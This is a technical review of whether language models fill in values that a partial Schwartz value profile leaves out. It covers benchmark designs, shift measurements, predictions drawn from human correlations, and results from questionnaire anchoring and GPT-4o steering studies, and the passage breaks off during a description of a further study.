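# Whether language models infer unspecified values from a partial value profile

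## Value profiles and what they leave out

A language model that gives advice has to weigh values against each other, such as safety against adventure, and by default it weighs them in much the same way for everyone. To fit the advice to the person asking, researchers have started giving the model a value profile, which lists values and how important each one is to that person. The profile is often partial, meaning that it omits some values relevant to the situation, but the model's answer will still express the omitted values at some strength. It is an open question whether the model sets them at the level that the named values make likely for a person (value inference) or arrives at their level in some other way.

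A user might ask whether to leave a secure job and start a business. Their profile records only that self-direction (independent thought and action) matters greatly to them. It has no entry for security, stimulation (novelty and challenge) or benevolence (the welfare of people close to them). The decision involves all three, because the user would give up a salary, might find the venture exciting, and would share the risk with any family.

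### The value circle

This research takes its definition of "value" from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz derives ten values from what people need to survive as organisms, deal with one another and keep their groups going. Conformity, for instance, follows from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and break up the group.

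Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so a single action can serve both, while pursuing one value tends to obstruct those on the opposite side. For example, quitting a job to start a business serves self-direction and stimulation but puts security at risk. Because the circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, researchers can divide it into as many parts as they find useful. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) divides it in three ways, into four higher-order groups, the ten original values, or a refined set of 19. The table follows the order of the circle, so the values in its first and last rows are also neighbours.

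| Higher-order group | Original value and its goal | Narrower values in the refined set |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
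| Self-enhancement | Power: status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity: restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition: respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability |
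| Self-transcendence | Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Adding humility and face (keeping up one's public image) brings the refined set to 19 values. Humility lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence, and face lies between conservation and self-enhancement.

The circle has good support as a description of people in general. Schwartz found the structure of ten values in samples from 67 nations. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries and largely recovered the order they had predicted. They also warn that the spacing may be uneven, so two values opposite each other on the circle need not be the pair in sharpest conflict. In about half the samples that had answered an earlier questionnaire, universalism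 and benevolence swapped places, which would make benevolence a direct neighbour of self-direction instead of two steps away. For the job question, it is therefore unclear exactly how much a wish for independence should tell us about care for family.

The associations are also modest. *Value Faces* (2026) reports correlations between the values that people's messages expressed, across 5,869 stretches of conversation from 79 chat logs. Adjacent values correlated at 0.28 on average, values two steps apart at 0.10, and opposing values at −0.19. Self-direction and stimulation had one of the strongest correlations, at 0.50, which means that either value accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Security is directly opposite self-direction on the ten-value circle, and the average opposing pair shares less than 4% of its variation. These figures come from ratings of chat messages,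 and questionnaire answers might give different ones. Still, they suggest that a guess about one person's unnamed values from one named value will often be wrong, even if the guesser knows the human pattern perfectly.

### From questionnaire to profile

Most of the profiles in this research come from the Portrait Values Questionnaire or follow its format. The questionnaire consists of short descriptions of people, matched to the respondent's gender. The respondent rates how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait for hedonism reads "It is important to her to have a good time". Nothing in the questions identifies values as the topic, so respondents can answer without a theory of their own values. The revised version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, and a respondent's raw score for a value is the average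 of the three ratings. The fine divisions between values are less reliable than the broad ones. The revised questionnaire separated all 19 values in 65% of the 90 samples that Schwartz examined.

Some people rate nearly every value highly and others rate almost none highly, so researchers usually centre the raw scores by subtracting each person's own average from each of that person's scores. If x_v is the raw score for value v and x̄ is the person's mean across all values, the centred score is u_v = x_v − x̄. Suppose two respondents both give self-direction a 5. The first averages 4.8 across the questionnaire, which gives a centred score of +0.2. The second averages 3.2, which gives +1.8, and only this person rates self-direction well above the other values. Schwartz prefers relative scores because behaviour depends on trade-offs. A decision usually advances some values and hinders others,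 so it depends on which of them the person ranks higher.

Because centred scores sum to zero, a partial profile contains some information about the values it omits. If one of ten values scores +1.8, the other nine must average −0.2. A model given only this information could infer that the unnamed values are slightly low on average, but not which ones are low.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a high average may reflect how strongly values guide a person in general, rather than noise. They also show that centring can change correlations substantially. In the meta-analysis they discuss, power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.57 with centred scores but only −0.25 with raw ones. In one of their own samples, 327 British psychology students, every pair of the ten values correlated positively in the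 raw ratings, even self-direction and security, which are supposedly opposites.

"Inferring as a person would" could mean inferring either the absolute or the relative importance of a value. If a model is told that self-direction matters greatly to someone, it might reasonably infer that security also matters a fair amount to them in absolute terms, and that it ranks lower than self-direction. The phrase "matters greatly" doesn't specify which kind of importance is meant. The relative reading is probably the useful one for advice about a hard choice, because the advice has to favor one option.

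### Writing to fit a profile

Value-conditioned generation means producing free text or a decision to fit a given value profile. Set-ups differ a good deal in how much of the profile the model receives. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), a model gets a scenario, a single Schwartz value and an instruction to express or suppress it, and writes one concrete action. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) study advice, using 152 varied profiles drawn from a representative sample of 959 Americans who had filled in the 57-item questionnaire. In one condition the model received a summary of all 19 priorities, and in another it received only a few that were relevant to the question.

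A third design, described in *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), rewrites an existing response to match a target on all ten values. One component estimates the values in the original response, v_orig. Another turns an instruction, such as a request for a more conservation-minded answer, into a set of offsets, Δv. The target is v_orig + Δv, with each entry kept between −1 and 1. A value with an offset of zero stays at its original level, and the training data favour zero offsets so that the rewrite preserves whatever the instruction did not target. If this system rewrote the job advice for more self-direction and the offset for security were zero, the target would keep the original caution about savings, whether or not people who prize independence usually share it.

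Steering means moving a model's output toward a value by prompting the model, training it or changing its internal activations (the numbers it calculates on the way to each word). For activation steering, researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses a value and one that does not, and compute the average difference in activations. They then add that difference to the activations while the model writes, which shifts the output toward the value without retraining. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Geometry* that in recent studies of the technique, researchers mostly check the one behaviour they steer and ignore what happens to the model's other values.

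Most of these studies use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a text and rates how strongly it expresses each value. The judge in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study scores all 19 values from 1 to 6. Across 3,060 paired ratings, its scores correlated with those of human readers at 0.48. This is moderate agreement, but trained people also agree only moderately with one another on this task.

Not every value bears on every question. Schwartz holds that values influence behaviour only when something activates them, and that features of the situation do most of the activating. His own illustration is close to the case here: a challenging job offer attracts people who value stimulation and looks threatening to people who value security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh turn this idea into a procedure. A language model gives each value a relevance score r_v of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question at hand, and the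 system multiplies it by the user's centred score:

s_v = u_v × r_v

The two values with the highest products become the targets. A request to convert miles into kilometres would score zero on every value, so the system would leave the answer unchanged. The job question would presumably score high on self-direction, security and stimulation, and low on values such as the preservation of nature.

The procedure assumes that the question alone determines which values are relevant, a simplification its designers acknowledge. Schwartz describes two women considering the same job, where one notices the freedom it offers and the other notices the limits it would put on her social life. Real requests often contain conflicts between values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in a quarter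 of the requests for personal advice.

### Missing is different from unimportant

A centred score below zero means the person ranks the value below their own average, and a score of zero means they rank it exactly at that average. A missing entry doesn't show where they rank it, so a system that treats it as zero is assuming that the user ranks the value at their average. The older Schwartz Value Survey also has separate ratings for a value that is not important to the respondent and a value the respondent opposes.

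The targeted prompt in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study tells the model which values to favour and can also list up to two relevant values that the user ranks low. When they removed the low-ranked values from the prompt, the advice fitted the users' profiles less well. In the job example, a profile with the entry "security matters little" would justify advice that skips savings and health insurance, but the absence of an entry for security would not justify this on its own.

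How much we can infer from a gap in a profile also depends on how it arose. We may learn something when a user writes out their values and never mentions security, but we learn very little when a program leaves it out to shorten a long profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept two target values because steering toward more of them at once tended to dilute each one and risked incoherent text. A user's third-ranked value is therefore dropped for reasons unrelated to that user, even though it may be very important to them.

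A value that a profile leaves out can also determine what someone chooses. In one experiment that Schwartz reports, 90 students in Israel chose how to split money with an unseen member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. In each of the other three groups, including the students who rated both values high, the figure was between 35% and 43%. The groups were small, but a profile that named only a student's high benevolence would have omitted their rating of power, which mattered most for predicting the choice.

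### Three views of the job advice

If the model infers the unnamed values as a person would, its advice to the would-be founder, compared with advice given without a profile, puts more weight on the excitement of the venture, less on the steady salary, and about the same on the family. If it leaves those values at their defaults, its advice favors independence more strongly but treats salary, excitement and family as it would without a profile. If side effects and stereotypes are at work, the unnamed values change in ways that don't follow from valuing self-direction. For example, the model might write for a stereotypical ruthless entrepreneur and ignore the family entirely.

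The main support for the inference view comes from *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told models to answer the 57-item questionnaire as a person for whom one given value matters, which is about as partial as a profile can be. The correlations among the answers were close to the circular pattern found in people, though answering a questionnaire differs from giving advice.

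The default view depends on which values models express unprompted. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models lean toward universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and away from power and achievement. The studies behind this finding date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may differ.

If the lean persists, security is the most informative of the three unnamed values in the example. A model at its default would urge the user to be careful with money, whereas a model that reasons from the value circle would do so less than usual. Benevolence is far less informative, because a high default and a weak link to self-direction both lead to advice that mentions the family. Any test therefore has to measure the shift in a value's expression from the default once the model has the profile, and compare it with the shift expected from human data.

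## How a test of value inference is designed and scored

A benchmark can reveal value inference only if the profile omits a value, the situation makes that value relevant, and someone rates how strongly the answer expresses it. Most benchmarks for value-conditioned generation fail to meet at least one of these conditions because their designers wanted to measure how well models follow stated values.

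### Designs that leave no gap to fill

VISA rewrites a response to fit a target that specifies all ten Schwartz values, so the rewriter has none to infer. Chen and colleagues train the rewriter with one reward for keeping the original facts and another for matching the target. They measure the match with cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when the proportions are identical. Their four-billion-parameter rewriter scored 0.71, up from 0.67 before training. Gemini-3-Pro scored about 0.75 with prompting alone but kept much less of the original meaning.

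These figures measure how well a model can control ten values at once. They do not show whether it infers unspecified values, because an offset of zero is an instruction to keep a value where it was, whereas leaving a value unnamed gives the model no instruction about it.

A single score across ten values also doesn't show which value changed. Suppose the target is 1 for self-direction and 0 for everything else. An answer with 1 for self-direction and 0.5 for stimulation has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the target, and so does an answer with 1 for self-direction and 0.5 for security. People who value self-direction highly tend to value stimulation too and to rank security lower, so a test of inference needs a separate score for each value to distinguish these two answers.

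VISA could infer unspecified values at one point, when it turns a short instruction into offsets. If someone asked for more self-direction and the system also returned a small positive offset for stimulation, it would be inferring a value the instruction didn't mention. Researchers could compare those offsets with human data, but the result would apply to a component trained for this one task and might not hold for an ordinary model reading a profile.

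*ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) removes unnamed values from its scenarios. It uses its own set of six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 writes a scenario around some of these, lists ten possible actions and scores each action from −1 to 1 on each chosen value. A language model then identifies the values in the text without relying on the original choice. A filter discards scenarios and actions that involve any other values, and human reviewers check what remains. The final dataset has 11,938 scenarios.

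This is a sensible way to build clean training data, but it removes the cases that would test inference. The filter would discard the job example if self-direction were the only chosen value, because the example also involves a salary and a family.

A follow-up test could still use the human data that Luo and colleagues collected. Forty people rated the importance of all six values and then ranked possible actions in 11 scenarios. Given the same ratings, the system picked a person's first choice 46% of the time, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o mini, did so 35% of the time. The follow-up could give the models only three of each person's six ratings, leaving three relevant values unnamed, and keep the rankings as the answer key.

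### Designs with a gap

Naming one value and scoring all of them puts the question most directly. For the would-be founder, the profile would name self-direction, and a judge would rate the advice on security, stimulation and benevolence as well. The best-developed method of this kind concerns attributes of text rather than values. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, ask models to rewrite texts and measure four attributes with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1, so any text is a point in a four-dimensional space. The original text is at z₀, the user's goal is at z\*, and the model's output lands at ẑ. Three measures follow:

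- Steering error is the distance from ẑ to z\*.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move (z₀ to z\*).
- Orthogonality is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the actual move (z₀ to ẑ).

Suppose a text starts at 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and the user asks only for a difficulty of 0.7. The model returns a text at 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality also rose by 0.2, although the user didn't mention it. The text moved a straight-line distance of 0.28 in total, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

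Real models behave much like this. When the request mentioned difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make harder texts more formal too. In the main test, where each request named three of the four attributes, its median orthogonality was 0.72, the lowest in the Llama family. At that value, the model changed the text about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

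To test value inference, the method needs a different goal for unnamed attributes. Chang and colleagues set that goal to "no change", so any movement counts as a side effect. This is reasonable for formality, since a user who asks for prose that is harder to read hasn't asked for more formal prose. But someone who prizes independence probably likes novelty somewhat more than average, and the method would penalize a model for inferring this. If researchers replaced "no change" with the level predicted from human data, the orthogonal error would include only movement that the named value doesn't justify.

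In the same study, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, before any further training, copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which guarantees an orthogonality of zero. Similarly, a model that ignores a value profile will show no shift in any unnamed value, which a careless scoring method would count as support for the default view. The test should therefore confirm that the named value shifted before measuring the others.

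Llama 3.3 70B also steered less accurately when a request went against the usual pattern. Its steering error was 0.40 when it was asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions. A value test could make a similar comparison between two profiles with high self-direction, one that doesn't mention security and one that states that security matters greatly. If the model's advice plays down security equally for both, the model is failing to separate two values it associates, rather than inferring a missing one.

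A third design removes one value from an otherwise full profile. This gives the model the most evidence, and it mirrors what happens when a program trims a long profile. Suppose a user ranks security low, and the model says little about savings when it advises them from the full profile. Once the security entry is removed, a model that infers values should still play down savings somewhat, while one that falls back on its default should return to its usual caution. The test has to include users who rank security high as well as low, because otherwise a model that never mentions savings would pass.

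If the profile uses centred scores, a model could calculate the missing value from the other nine without using any information about how people's values are related, because the ten scores sum to zero. Raw ratings and profiles written in words avoid this problem.

An existing benchmark contains much of the data needed for a test that leaves some values unspecified. The Moral Integrity Corpus consists of morally loaded questions from the forum AskReddit and chatbot replies annotated by crowd workers. Its labels come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned the annotations into scores. Each annotator's verdict counted as +1 on a foundation if the reply agreed with a moral rule tied to that foundation, −1 if it disagreed and 0 otherwise. The researchers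 added up three annotators' verdicts and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. A target sets levels for one to six foundations, and the model has to choose the reply whose scores come closest.

A target that names only care is a partial profile. The accuracy score ignores the other five moral foundations, but every reply has labels for all six, so the same data can show whether a care-only target shifts a model's choices on another foundation, such as authority. The shift would be the average authority label of the replies the model picks with a care-only target, minus the average for those it picks with no target. Adams and colleagues calculated the no-target averages to show the models' built-in leanings.

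Ready-made replies limit what such a calculation could establish. A reply that scores high on care may also score high on fairness, so even a simple program that read only the care labels would produce a shift in fairness. A model would have to exceed that program's shift to show any inference. The models also had trouble with the basic task. When a prompt described the target, Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters both chose correctly about 55% of the time, and the researchers' own method reached 58% to 59%, compared with about 50% for random choice. If a model barely responds to the foundations in the target, its choices carry little information about the foundations left out.

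### Measuring the shift

Free text avoids the problem of ready-made replies, since the model can set each value separately. For an unnamed value v and a given question, the shift is

shift(v) = rating of v with the profile − rating of v without it

where each rating is an average over several answers, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a judge rates security at 4.5 out of 6 in the ordinary job advice and at 4.1 once the profile names self-direction, the shift is −0.4.

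Without the subtraction, researchers would attribute to the profile things that the model writes anyway. Assistant-style responses already strongly favor certain values. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average score on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.51 for self-direction and 0.39 for achievement. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues removed people's preferences from their system, its rankings were still 61% similar to people's own rankings, compared with 73% for the complete system.

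The answer written without a profile is one of three controls that a good test needs. Another is the answer written from the full profile, which shows whether the model can adjust its answer to a value that the profile states. Predictions from human data give a value's importance to someone in standard deviations, while a judge rates text on a six-point scale, and the full-profile answers can also be used to convert between the two. Suppose that, across many full profiles, each extra standard deviation of importance for security raises the rating by 0.5. If the rating shifts by −0.4, the model is writing as if the user were 0.8 standard deviations below average on security.

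The remaining control is an irrelevant profile of equal length, such as a list of how much the user cares about typefaces, window seats and loose-leaf tea. Any personal detail might make an answer longer or warmer, which could itself change the rating for security. If the irrelevant list shifted the rating by −0.3, only −0.1 of the original −0.4 shift would be due to the named value.

A shift of zero means that the model stayed at its default, while a zero in the human data means an average person, and these baselines may differ. For example, a model whose default is unusually cautious might mention savings less when given any person's profile. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the test twice, with self-direction very important in one profile and very unimportant in the other, and measuring the difference between the two answers, which doesn't depend on the default.

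The judge also needs a way to record that a value never came up. *Value Faces*, the source of the chat-message correlations in the previous section, let the rater answer "No data" after pilot tests without that option produced artificially low ratings for values that nobody had discussed. Self-direction received a rating in over 94% of the conversations, but tradition in only 18%. If a profile leads a model to write shorter advice that never mentions money, a judge without this option might report that the advice opposes security. It is safer to report how often a value appears and, separately, how it is rated when it does.

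### What human data predict

Once researchers have a shift, they need to know how large it ought to be. Suppose that every value is standardised, so the average person scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, and that scores follow a roughly normal distribution. The expected level of an unnamed value is then

expected score = r × R⁻¹ × n

Here n lists the person's scores on the named values, r lists the correlation of the unnamed value with each named one, and R⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of correlations among the named values. The inverse prevents double counting by reducing the weights of two named values that nearly always go together, since the second adds little to the first. The share of variance that the named values explain is r × R⁻¹ × rᵀ, with the correlations in place of the scores.

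The average correlations from *Value Faces* can illustrate the size of these predictions. After allowing for each participant's overall level, they are 0.26 for adjacent values, 0.09 for values two steps apart and −0.17 for opposing values. If only one value is named, the prediction is its correlation with the unnamed value times its score, so an adjacent value at +2 gives 0.26 × 2 = 0.52. If both neighbours of an unnamed value are named at +2, the formula also accounts for the correlation between them. They are two steps apart, so that correlation is 0.09 and the prediction is (0.26 + 0.26) × 2 ÷ (1 + 0.09) = 0.95.

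| Named values, each at +2 standard deviations | Expected score of the unnamed value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One adjacent value | +0.52 | 7% |
| One opposing value | −0.34 | 3% |
| The neighbours on both sides | +0.95 | 12% |
| The same two, if they correlated at 0.26 | +0.83 | 11% |
| Two values on the same side, one and two steps away | +0.56 | 7% |

The bottom row shows that a second value adds little when it mostly repeats the information in the first. Even nine values together explain only about 15% of the variance in the tenth on an idealised circle that uses the average correlation at each distance.

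For the user who wants to start a business, self-direction at +2 predicts a score of +0.52 for stimulation, +0.18 for benevolence and −0.34 for security. These predictions use average correlations, but correlations vary considerably between pairs of values. Self-direction's own correlation with stimulation is 0.50, which would put stimulation at +1.0, and tradition and conformity correlated at 0.61. A test is most likely to detect inference with strongly correlated pairs like these, and it should use each pair's own correlation.

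These numbers can illustrate the method, but they can't serve as the standard. They come from the chats of only 18 people, most of them young and all of them current or former university students. They also measure which values appear together in a conversation, whereas completing a profile requires knowing which values the same people hold. The two can differ; for example, one participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another expressed more power and less benevolence in his messages for a group project he led than in those for a project where he was an ordinary member.

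A proper standard would use questionnaire answers from a large sample that resembles the model's users. Researchers would also have to decide between raw and centred scores, and the choice can reverse the prediction. A user who rates self-direction very highly should get advice with slightly more attention to security if the standard is based on the raw ratings of Borg and Bardi's students.

### When a large shift is worse than none

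The expected scores are small because most people differ from the typical pattern. In the illustrative figures, more than a third of people at +2 on one value are above average on the opposing value. A model that reads "self-direction matters greatly" and writes as if the user doesn't care about security at all has shifted in the right direction but much too far. A test that counts every shift in the predicted direction as a success would reward this over-inference.

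The cost is easy to calculate. Let the correlation between a named and an unnamed value be r, and suppose that the model guesses the unnamed score by multiplying the named score by some factor b. Across many people, the average squared error of its guesses is

error = 1 − 2br + b²

For adjacent values, where r is 0.26, a model that ignores the connection (b = 0) has an error of 1.00. The error is lowest, at 0.93, when b is 0.26. It returns to 1.00 at b = 0.52 and reaches 1.48 for a model that copies the adjacent value's score (b = 1). In general, a model that shifts an unnamed value by more than twice the expected amount has a larger error than a model that doesn't shift it at all.

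The −0.4 shift from the job example corresponds to −0.8 standard deviations on security, more than twice the illustrative standard of −0.34 for a user at +2 on self-direction. The shift is in the direction the value circle predicts, but it is so large that these users would on average be better off if the model treated them as average on security.

By the same arithmetic, perfect inference from a single neighbouring value cuts a model's error by only 7%, so the inference view and the default view predict very similar accuracy. Telling them apart takes a large sample. A study needs about 115 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 at the 5% significance level, and about 270 to detect the correlation of −0.17 between opposing values. The 40 people in Luo and colleagues' study would be too few for either.

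### Scoring against individuals

The formula describes what to expect of people on average, so a model could match it exactly and still be wrong about a particular user, who has to live with the advice. To find out how often this happens, researchers need people whose unspecified values they can check.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a language model to condense examples of how a person rated a set of items into a profile, a short description of the values behind the ratings. A second model, the decoder, uses the profile to estimate how that person would rate other items. The profiles preserved 70% of the useful information in the examples and were more informative than demographic details such as age or gender. The decoder's estimates also changed in understandable ways when a profile's content changed.

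Each profile belongs to a real rater, so researchers can check the decoder's predictions against that rater's own judgments. They could delete everything about one value from a profile and have the decoder predict the rater's judgments on items where that value matters. They would then compare its accuracy with the complete profile, the shortened profile and no profile. If the deletion reduces accuracy less for raters who fit the usual human pattern than for raters who depart from it, the decoder is filling the gap from that pattern. If accuracy falls by about the same amount for both groups, the remaining accuracy probably comes from the values still in the profile.

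The method has limits. The decoder predicts ratings, which are much simpler than a page of career advice. The profiles are prose without numerical scores, so applying the human formula would require the same raters to fill in a values questionnaire. A profile built from someone's past ratings may also omit a value because none of the rated items involved it. Researchers should therefore delete values that the profile contained, since they have no answer to check against if a value was missing from the start.

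## The case that models complete a profile as people would

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people's values are correlated. Someone who writes warmly about independence often writes warmly about novelty too, and less often about obedience. A model has to learn these correlations to predict text well. On the inference view, a model given a profile that names one value therefore raises that value, infers what sort of person the user is, and adjusts the other values to suit that person.

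The strongest version of the view is that naming one value is enough to set all the others. For the would-be founder, naming self-direction alone would also change the advice about excitement and salary. Values next to the named one should rise, values opposite it should fall, and those in between should change little. Researchers can check this prediction in a model's answers and activations.

### One named value, 57 answers

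In a study published at ICLR in 2025, Rozen and colleagues used a method they call value anchoring. The prompt gives a questionnaire's instructions and adds "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity to rules. The researchers took these phrases from a different questionnaire, so the anchor did not repeat the items the model then had to rate.

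The model received all 57 items in one session. Three of them measure the anchored value, and the other 54 measure 18 values that the prompt never mentions. For comparison, the researchers also tried a prompt with no added information and prompts that gave the model a name, demographic details or a short character sketch. They ran 300 sessions with each kind of prompt on six models, all now old: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2.

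The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Rozen and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across a model's sessions and drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. In people, the values on this map form roughly a circle. The researchers laid the model's map over the human one and added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value, so a perfect match would score 0.

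| Prompt | Distance from the human map, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| One anchored value | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A character sketch written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| No added information | 0.42 to 0.92 |

The ranges cover all six models at two temperatures (settings for how random a model's choices are). Anchoring gave the best match or tied for best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. Without added information, the models tended to either give nearly the same answers in every session or contradict themselves on items about the same value.

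The most direct support for inference comes from a further analysis by Rozen and colleagues, who placed each anchored value at position zero and averaged the scores across all anchors at each distance around the circle. Scores were highest at the anchor, nearly as high for its neighbours, and lowest for values on the far side. A sine curve fitted the results well for every model except the smaller Gemma. If the unnamed values had stayed at their defaults, the scores would have peaked only at the anchor and been flat everywhere else.

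A model that answers 57 items in a row might simply keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the researchers gave the Llama models one item at a time, the distance from the human map stayed at 0.18 for the smaller model and rose only from 0.10 to 0.14 for the larger one, so the result does not depend on presenting the items as a batch. This doesn't rule out the consistency explanation, though, because a model that can still see its earlier answers can build on them.

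GPT-4's defaults also persisted. Averaged over all the anchors, it rated the protection of nature 0.98 points above its own mean, while people rate it 0.10 below theirs. It rated dominance over others 2.14 points below its mean, while people rate it 1.40 below theirs. The anchors therefore shifted the values around a default that was more caring than the average person's. This is compatible with the inference view, which concerns only how values shift from the default.

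It is unclear where models learned the pattern. Earlier studies that counted value-related words in newspapers and social media did not find the circle. Rozen and colleagues suggest that word counts miss context, which a language model takes into account. They also suggest that models may have learned the pattern later, when developers trained them to be helpful assistants. Comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training could distinguish between the two explanations.

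### Steering GPT-4o toward one value

Values questionnaires differ greatly from the questions people ask chatbots, so *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from more realistic material. It uses 104 queries from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby, and GPT-4o wrote five replies to each from different points of view. About 46 people rated each reply for similarity to their own thoughts and filled in a short values questionnaire. A reply counts towards a value if people who hold that value tended to rate it highly, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The model being tested rates the same replies on the same six-point scale.

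In the steering test, Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile that named and defined one value, then compared its ratings with the ones it gave without a profile. Naming power raised the rating for power by 0.55 and the rating for achievement, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle of values, by 0.49. It lowered the rating for universalism, on the opposite side of the circle, by 1.10. The researchers list other pairs that moved as Schwartz's theory predicts. For example, naming hedonism raised stimulation and lowered both tradition and conformity.

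Other results fit the theory less well. Naming benevolence raised the benevolence score by only 0.11 but raised the security score by 1.08, although conformity and tradition lie between the two on the circle. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But the benevolence score may have had little room to rise, because all three dated versions of GPT-4o that they tested already scored higher on benevolence than on any other value.

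In the founder's case, naming self-direction raised security by 0.39 and lowered benevolence by 0.32, both the reverse of the human pattern. But GPT-4o seems to put more weight on security whenever it plays a particular person. Security rose under eight of the ten profiles, including those for power and achievement. Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 demographic personas, such as "male" or "left-wing", and every one of them raised security and lowered benevolence.

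The published numbers allow a rough correction for this. For each pair of values, the table compares the shift under the relevant profile with the average shift under the eight profiles that name neither value. Those eight are spread all around the circle, so their specific effects should partly cancel out.

| Named value | Unnamed value | Shift | Average under the other eight profiles | Difference |
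|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Universalism | −1.10 | −0.18 | −0.92 |
| Power | Achievement | +0.49 | −0.09 | +0.58 |
| Benevolence | Security | +1.08 | +0.31 | +0.77 |
| Self-direction | Stimulation | +0.10 | −0.22 | +0.32 |
| Self-direction | Benevolence | −0.32 | −0.35 | +0.03 |
| Self-direction | Security | +0.39 | +0.40 | −0.01 |

The results for power and the anomaly for benevolence both remain after the correction. For self-direction, stimulation still rises clearly, but the other two values barely change. If GPT-4o behaved this way when giving advice, it would emphasize the excitement of starting a business more while remaining just as careful about the salary. The comparison covers only one model and has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

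The rise in achievement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The selection rule allows a reply to count towards both power and achievement, and people who hold one of these values often hold the other. A model that only rated power-related replies more highly would therefore score higher on achievement too. The fall in universalism is harder to explain this way, because the model had to give lower ratings to replies that people who value universalism liked.

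### Right direction, wrong size

In the universalism result, the unnamed value moved twice as far as the named one, whereas in people the link between opposing values is weak. Han and colleagues did not test a full profile, so these shifts cannot be converted into standard deviations, but the ratio suggests over-inference.

Their demographic personas show the same tendency. These personas specify no values, so the model has to infer all of them. GPT-4o scored 0.51 higher on conformity as a man than as a woman, while the gap among 37,498 respondents to the European Social Survey was 0.02. It scored 0.74 higher on hedonism as a left-wing persona than as a right-wing one, compared with 0.03 in the survey. On tradition, it scored 0.58 higher as a man than as a woman, although women scored slightly higher than men in the survey. The model and the survey respondents rated different items, so the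 sizes of these gaps are not strictly comparable, but measurement differences alone seem unlikely to explain a discrepancy as large as the one on conformity.

Rozen and colleagues' map doesn't show this kind of error well, because it mainly captures how the values are arranged. A model that exaggerated all the links between values could produce much the same circle. Their result is good evidence that models link the same values people do, but much weaker evidence that they link them as loosely.

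### From ratings to behaviour

One objection is that nearly all of this evidence consists of questionnaire ratings. Aside from the wider doubt about what a questionnaire measures in a machine, the standard questionnaires and studies that use them have probably appeared in models' training data, as Han and colleagues note. A model could therefore have learned the value circle as a textbook fact and might reproduce it on a questionnaire without using it anywhere else. If so, the pattern should weaken or vanish when the questions are not about values.

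In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested this with seven models, from the old Flan-T5-XXL to GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025. They used one prompt for each of the ten values and ran each prompt 100 times. Each prompt began with a sentence such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then defined the value.

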